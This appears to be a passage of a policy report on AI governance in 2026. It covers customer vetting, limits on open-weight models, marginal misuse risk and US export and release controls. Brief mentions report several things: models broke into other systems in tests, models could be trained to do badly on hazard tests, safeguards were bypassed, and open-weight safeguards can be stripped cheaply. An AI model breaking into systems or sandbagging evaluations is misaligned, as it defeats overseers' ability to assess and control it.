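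Defenders gain time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The benefit can spread well beyond the members, because a repair to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. But members may find flaws faster than they can repair them. If a model finds 100 flaws a week and engineers can fix 30, 910 will remain unrepaired after 13 weeks. The head start may not last much longer than those 13 weeks. A little over three months after Mythos appeared, the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although that doesn't mean it matched Mythos at finding flaws.

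The same head start can help members against their competitors. Suppose two companies sell security reviews and only the larger one has access to the model. If it can finish a review in a day and its rival needs two weeks, customers will move to it, and many may stay after the rival gets access. A software maker could also advertise that it had checked its products with a model its competitors can't use.

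Even an impartial developer has a financial reason to prefer large customers. A $5,000 vetting cost would be 0.05% of the revenue from an organisation that spends $10 million a year, but half of the revenue from one that spends $10,000. Vetting can also protect the developer from competition. Vetted organisations get used to its model, while a new developer with an equally capable model has to build a vetting department before it can sell that model responsibly.

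### Evidence from banks

Banks have much longer experience with customer checks. American law requires each bank to have a compliance programme with independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers, according to *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules.

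Complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs small banks more in proportion to their size. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, studied 11 banks and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities was one of the most expensive parts of compliance. Eleven banks are too few for a national estimate, and a gap of this size would probably not drive many small banks out of business.

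Some customers lose access altogether. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the same office reported that about 80% of surveyed banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators. A bank that earns $300 a year from a customer and has to spend $1,000 on extra checks will want to close the account even if it believes the customer is honest. A cloud company might close a small foreign laboratory's account for the same reason.

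The effect of bank customer checks on crime seems small. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, reported that authorities seize or freeze probably around 0.2% of laundered criminal money. This figure leaves out crimes that the checks deter and cases that bank records help to solve, so it understates the benefit by an unknown amount.

Large institutions don't necessarily do the checks well. Bank of America admitted violations in the FinCEN order, and Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* puts its settlement with the Treasury at $1.2 billion. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that regulators accused American Express of failing to properly detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade. These cases weaken the argument that a few large, well-funded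 companies are the safest ones to control a dangerous technology. Enforcement may matter more than size. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them, and that reports rose sharply after one bank received a $500,000 penalty.

How much of this evidence carries over depends heavily on the number of customers. Suppose a check catches 80% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million customers, including 100 malicious ones, it would catch 80 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Among 100 companies renting enough compute to train a frontier model, it would wrongly flag about one, and officials could examine that case by hand. The experience of banks therefore counts more heavily against Commerce's 2024 proposal than against Egan and Heim's.

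### Surveillance and private verification

A government that requires companies to keep customer records for one purpose can use them for another. In June 2026 the Treasury gave banks a list of "red flags" for spotting undocumented customers, part of the Trump administration's measures against immigration, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Warns Banks of 'Red Flags' Tied to Undocumented Customers* (2026). In November, FinCEN proposed changing what banks collect about the owners of business accounts. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that some of the changes concern immigration status. Records of who uses which AI model could similarly help a government watch journalists or political opponents.

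Supporters of compute checks reply that a cloud company can verify much without reading its customers' work. Egan and Heim would rely on chip-hours, the type of chips and how they are connected. Heim and colleagues think such data is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. Checking what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, still requires access to the customer's code and data. With more research, "confidential computing", which hides a customer's work even from the cloud company, might let the customer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

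Similar methods could help detect customers who divide a large project among several cloud companies. If four companies each supply a quarter of the compute for a 10²⁶ run, no company's share triggers even the 50% warning. The companies could compare customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

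These techniques hide what customers do, but the cloud company still knows who they are. For access to models, an independent body could hide identities too, by vetting security researchers and giving each a digital credential that shows the developer only that the holder passed. A small security company could then be vetted once and use the credential with every developer, which would reduce the advantage of large customers. However, investigators would want to be able to identify the holder after an attack, so the body would have to keep the names, and a government could demand them.

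### What customer checks can't reach

Customer checks work best against customers who need a lot of rented computing power for a long time, and fewer dangerous projects fit that description as training takes less computing power. The November rule limits how many chips a data centre can provide without a licence, but not how long it can provide them. The following figures are for a Chinese company that stays just under the limit with 760 chips. As in the earlier example, the computing power needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year.

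| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Training time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Under 5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 16 days |

The limit makes the project impractical at first but hardly matters after three years. The Commerce Department could lower the limit, but the checks would then apply to many more ordinary customers. Renting 760 chips at $2 an hour costs about $13 million a year, which few companies spend. Renting 76 costs $1.3 million, which many medium-sized businesses can afford.

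Some dangerous projects use too little computing power to be noticed. Egan and Heim concede that specialised models raising concerns about chemical weapons or cyberattacks already existed in 2023 and didn't need massive amounts of compute, and they would leave those models to other safeguards. Cloud companies and developers also can't check someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

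## Restrictions on open-weight models

Most measures against the misuse of a model have to come before its developer publishes the weights. After that, the developer can't withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place, as the UK government's AI Security Institute confirms in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing a recent model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

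Irreversible release also makes open models the main check on incumbents. A customer with its own copy doesn't have to accept a supplier's new price and can't lose access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and, according to Lawfare, marketed it as offering borderless access. Anyone who downloaded it, whether a hospital or a criminal, could keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decided.

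### What each restriction can still do after release

| Restriction | Whom it acts on | Effect on attackers once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Release ban or licence | Developers within the law's reach | None |
| Liability for misuse | Developers, and companies that run models for others | Small, because attackers can run private copies |
| Export controls | Developers and foreign buyers of models or chips | None on existing copies, though chip controls may delay the next model |
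| Procurement ban | Public bodies and their contractors | None |
| Official warning | Cautious buyers, such as banks | None |

A release ban or licence is the only one of these restrictions that can keep a dangerous model entirely out of attackers' hands, but it works only on developers who obey the law that imposes it. The essay *Responsibility follows control* accepts that the strongest argument for blocking a release is that it can't be undone. It still argues for blocking a model only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time.

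Liability could end open release without a ban. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment because someone misuses its model, an expected cost of $10 million. A developer with ten million paying customers can recover that by charging each of them $1 more, but one that gives its model away has no price to raise. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite, a legal safe harbour for open-weight releases. Governments can also put the liability on companies that host open models and rent access to them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often in the best position to act. Hosts can monitor their customers, though an attacker who expects this can avoid using a host.

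Export controls have a similar gap. A US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing the weights. Controlling published weights would also be hard. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such controls would force developers to check their customers and would do little about domestic misuse. The United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist, the Entity List, but the company still published some of the most capable open models in the world.

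After an open-weight model is released, procurement bans and warnings still influence banks, hospitals and government contractors, but not the people most likely to misuse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights that banning American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Bans and warnings may still be justified on other grounds, such as the fear that a foreign developer has hidden a flaw in its model.

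### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights might be unconstitutional in the United States. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission to publish. The closest precedent is a case about encryption. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission under its export rules for both the source code and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech.

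*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the view that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a model's weights. The paper still classes a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Another Lawfare article argues that rules on language models deserve strict scrutiny, the most demanding test a court can apply. It is unclear which view would win.

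*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building speech protections into any licensing scheme. One precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to justify a ban. Similar rules for weights would spare small developers much of the delay and expense that make licensing a barrier. They would also make urgent bans harder to impose, and officials would have to prove the danger of a model that few outsiders had tested.

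### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each major open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. The scores come from an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind on its release. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

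Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. The lag is longer for hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for the open models it tested up to mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

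A shorter lag between leading closed models and comparable open-weight models helps competition but harms security. If the lag falls from six months to two, both customers and criminals get a cheap alternative four months sooner.

### Marginal risk in late 2026

Restricting a model prevents only the harm that the model would add, which is called its marginal risk. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt serious cyberattacks each year and 100 succeed with existing tools. If a new open model would raise that to 150, its marginal risk is 50 successful attacks a year. If another developer will publish an equally capable model three months later, blocking the first one prevents only about 12 successful attacks.

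By this test, Amazon's Ergo probably added little to what attackers could do. When it came out on 1 December, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall. Ergo would matter to attackers only if it were better than Kimi at something dangerous or much easier to run. The same reasoning applies to most American open models as long as Chinese ones are ahead, so a ban that binds only American developers is hard to defend as a misuse control.

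The leading open models pose a more serious risk, at least for hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers have long studied fixes in this way, so the model makes an existing kind of attack faster and cheaper. A closed model might do the same, but its developer could notice and ban the customer.

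In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To determine the marginal risk, investigators would have to establish whether the attacker could have succeeded with another tool. In AISI's tests, the simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that gets through them might fail against a well-defended company.

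The public evidence is thinner for biological weapons. The fact that GLM-5.2 will answer doesn't show how much its answers would help a novice in a laboratory. The argument for caution is that the damage could be far greater and harder to repair. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait for proof of marginal risk, since that proof might come from an outbreak.

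### Removing dangerous knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Moonshot tried an option in between when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between models.

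This method can still work after a model is published. A user can train a model to stop refusing, but a model that never learned something has to learn it from new material. The method is less suited to hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill that Moonshot has every reason to keep improving. It may work better for pathogens, since a model can be useful to nearly everyone without detailed knowledge of how to make one. Anthropic's statement mentions the company's research with AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open models safer.

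The harm to competition seems small. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open models on Raschka's index a month after its weights were released. If a regulator required developers to remove such material from their training data instead of banning release, customers would still have nearly the same alternative to the incumbents. But small developers would have to pay for the filtering, and a company that adapts another developer's model can't filter the data already used to train it.

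### What open models do to prices and use

Open models are much cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. On a broader set of tests, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla supports open AI, but its report also covers the weaknesses of open models.

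Open models are cheaper to use than closed ones but earn little of the market's revenue. Brookings, citing the researchers Nagle and Yue, gives them 20% of use and 4% of revenue, which implies that a unit of use costs about a sixth as much on an open model as on a closed one. However, revenue figures miss companies that run models on their own computers. Airbnb handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day with an assistant that uses Alibaba's open Qwen models, and has paid no Chinese developer for the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

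These figures don't prove that open models force closed developers to charge less. Prices for a given level of ability were already falling quickly, so a price cut after an open release might have happened anyway. A better study would compare prices for tasks that an open model had just become able to do with prices for tasks that still required a closed one. It might find the pattern described by the newsletter Interconnects AI, in which costs drop sharply once a freely licensed model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Open models would then limit what incumbents can charge for older abilities much more than what they can charge for the newest ones.

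Much of the competition from open models is Chinese. From November to December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, came from Chinese developers, and users had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. These figures come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as cited by longform.social. Downloads aren't the same as commercial use, but even a ban limited to Chinese models would remove much of American customers' choice.

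### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over banning open-weight models began in mid-July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model as approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, wrote that open weights are "effectively ungovernable" and discourage investment in AI. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Ball on how the government could act without a ban. In his account, officials would only have to warn that Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control), which would create enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off".

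One argument for restrictions is that free models could discourage investment by leaving developers too little time to recover their spending. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month from it until a free equivalent appears. If that takes six months, the developer makes a $2 billion profit, but if it takes three, the developer loses $1 billion and investors won't fund the next model. There is little sign so far of investors holding back, judging by Anthropic's huge commitments to pay for computing capacity.

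There is also a reasonable case for warnings, because a bank can't find a backdoor by inspecting a model's billions of weights, and a warning is quick to issue and leaves researchers free to use the model. But officials can issue a warning without proof, and companies that lose customers as a result have no licence decision to appeal. A start-up that has built its product on a Chinese model could lose all its bank customers in a week, even if the model is harmless.

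David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House official for AI, responded that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he directed this charge at Anthropic on a podcast soon afterwards. Sacks argued that calling Chinese models tainted by theft would cripple American open-source AI, because companies such as Cursor and Thinking Machines have built on Kimi K2.5. These companies run their own copies and send no data to China. Sacks also distinguished stealing a model's weights from distillation, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own right to learn from other people's published work. Dellinger distrusts Sacks, who reportedly has nearly 500 stakes in AI-linked companies and has opposed AI regulation generally. The companies'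 own copies of a Chinese model could also still contain a backdoor.

According to Dellinger and Axios, the administration had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, holding American hosts responsible for the risks of Chinese models, and imposing sanctions for distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and give a few providers control of a critical technology. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only days later, after news coverage had focused on their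 absence. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He called instead for keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with the letter that open weights help competition, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted to settle the question by testing.

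In his headline, Masnick calls this a wish to ban everything that makes open models good. That is unfair to the testing proposal, which would apply to Anthropic too, but partly fair to the other two. Limits on chips and distillation would slow the developers of Anthropic's strongest cheap rivals, whatever Anthropic's motives. The tests, like FRONTIER's assessments, could also disadvantage open models, because users can remove their safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but says restricting access may favour large AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects both a ban and an exemption for open models, and would require their developers, like other developers, to reduce foreseeable risks.

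### The House report on Chinese models

Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Congress meanwhile advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published their own investigation, which examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker Anysphere. The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

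The chairs compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and of selling below cost with state support to make other countries dependent. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

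The dependence argument is stronger for future models than for existing ones. Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb runs through American providers. But it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, and a company that relied entirely on them would then have to keep using an ageing version or switch. Airbnb plays down its exposure, saying it relies overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

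The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bar would affect more than government work if contractors dropped Chinese models from all their products to avoid maintaining two systems. How much that would help closed incumbents depends on how capable the American open-weight alternative is. A contractor that replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the report, would be using a model almost three months behind in capability by Raschka's measure.

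## Government control over releases and its ties with leading labs

A government can't recall an open-weight model, but it can make the developer of a closed model switch it off. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026. By the end of September, it had also limited an OpenAI release, agreed on an unpublished review process with leading developers, and signed a safety pact with six companies. Officials did this without a licensing law from Congress, using export controls and requests to companies that had strong reasons to stay on good terms with them.

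### What each side needs from the other

The government wants frontier models for military work and defending its networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

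Officials also depend on what developers tell them about their models, especially when agencies have few specialists. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, complaining of "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Khan served a rival administration, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) likewise reports that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety programmes.

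The companies want contracts, permission to release their models and protection from harsher rules. Sources at leading labs told Axios in May that their companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" and partly to get defensive tools to the people who protect networks.

The government is therefore a customer of the companies whose products it reviews. Suppose a developer is arguing with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract while other officials review a model that should earn it $670 million a month. A nine-day delay would cost the developer about as much as losing the contract, so it may give way on the contract even if nobody mentions the review. The developer also has leverage over the government. If agencies use its models to find flaws in their own networks, blocking the next version leaves them with an older tool.

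### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first clash of 2026 was over the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, notes that no American company had received that label before.

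The government can reasonably argue that voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces but not a supplier's executives, and that an army can't depend on a product whose maker may object to a mission. That would justify buying from someone else. It is harder to see why a disagreement over contract terms makes an American supplier a security risk, a label that hurts a company much more than losing a contract.

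OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to suspend the designation. Some legal commentators had expected the designation to fail immediately, but it was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

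### Executive Order 14409

The administration issued its first general policy on releases on 2 June, in an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had shown in April how good AI was becoming at hacking, and the order deals almost entirely with that danger. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would apparently not qualify.

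Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get the model before the public, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners got it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* observes that the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves or set criteria for choosing them.

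The companies had some success in shaping the order. An earlier version, which Trump postponed in May, had a 90-day review period. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the change the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

The administration says the order avoids burdensome regulation. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but it does not promise that the government won't block them. Another clause preserves all the legal powers agencies already have, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

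The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in a voluntary scheme for controlling misuse: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality.

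The concern was that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports said the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because the government didn't publish its evidence. A rule based on nationality doesn't fit the concern well, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

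Amazon's chief executive had taken the problem to the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it also owns part of the company and supplies it, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. The rivalry is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive.

The law firm Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence, for instance in China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give concern about this risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreigner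 in the world.

The directive was new in other ways. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights rather than the model itself, and Commerce had long held that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it had none. Private letters of this kind are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

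Critics objected mainly to the lack of a standard. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. R Street called the directive the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. According to the Just Security article on the directive, Commerce could end that speculation by explaining the threat and how a company could remove it.

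Commerce relaxed the directive in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to Lawfare, both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

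### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

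Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web describes roughly 20 government-approved partners and calls this the first American frontier release under a government-managed access list. In July CNBC reported that the White House was moving to control such lists more generally.

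On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, the administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's product, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. No public order had required OpenAI to wait, but the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A developer that delays its product until officials agree has in practice asked for a licence, so the case is good evidence of de facto licensing, at least for that summer.

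One AI executive complained to Politico of "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Unlike the controls the executive was describing, the EU's AI Act is published and doesn't make developers wait for permission.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework that the June order had called for. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, many of them collected by the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan. Her *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither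 "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

Under the framework, developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the administration. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's own employees have limited access. If this is accurate, the framework covers what a company does with a model before release, which many other proposals don't cover. Leading developers would also lose up to a month of work with their best research tool.

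There are security reasons for keeping part of such a framework secret. If the exact hacking tests were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign spies could learn which abilities worry American agencies most. But those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way to contest a decision. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

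Criticism came from people who usually disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to handle oversight so that people could question it.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

In the third stage, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public pledge on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee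 of the board oversees them all. The companies must also ensure that their models don't break into other systems, as several models had done in tests that summer.

The Accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only a start. According to the Accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

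One of the signatories, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the first draft of the pact. A source told Semafor that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), in The Next Web, adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Amazon still released its open model Ergo on 1 December, so signing doesn't seem to be a condition for releasing a model, although the framework appears to leave out open-weight models anyway.

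A government task force now handles the details. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting its 120-day work period, and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and announced their first deadlines.

| Deadline | What the companies committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
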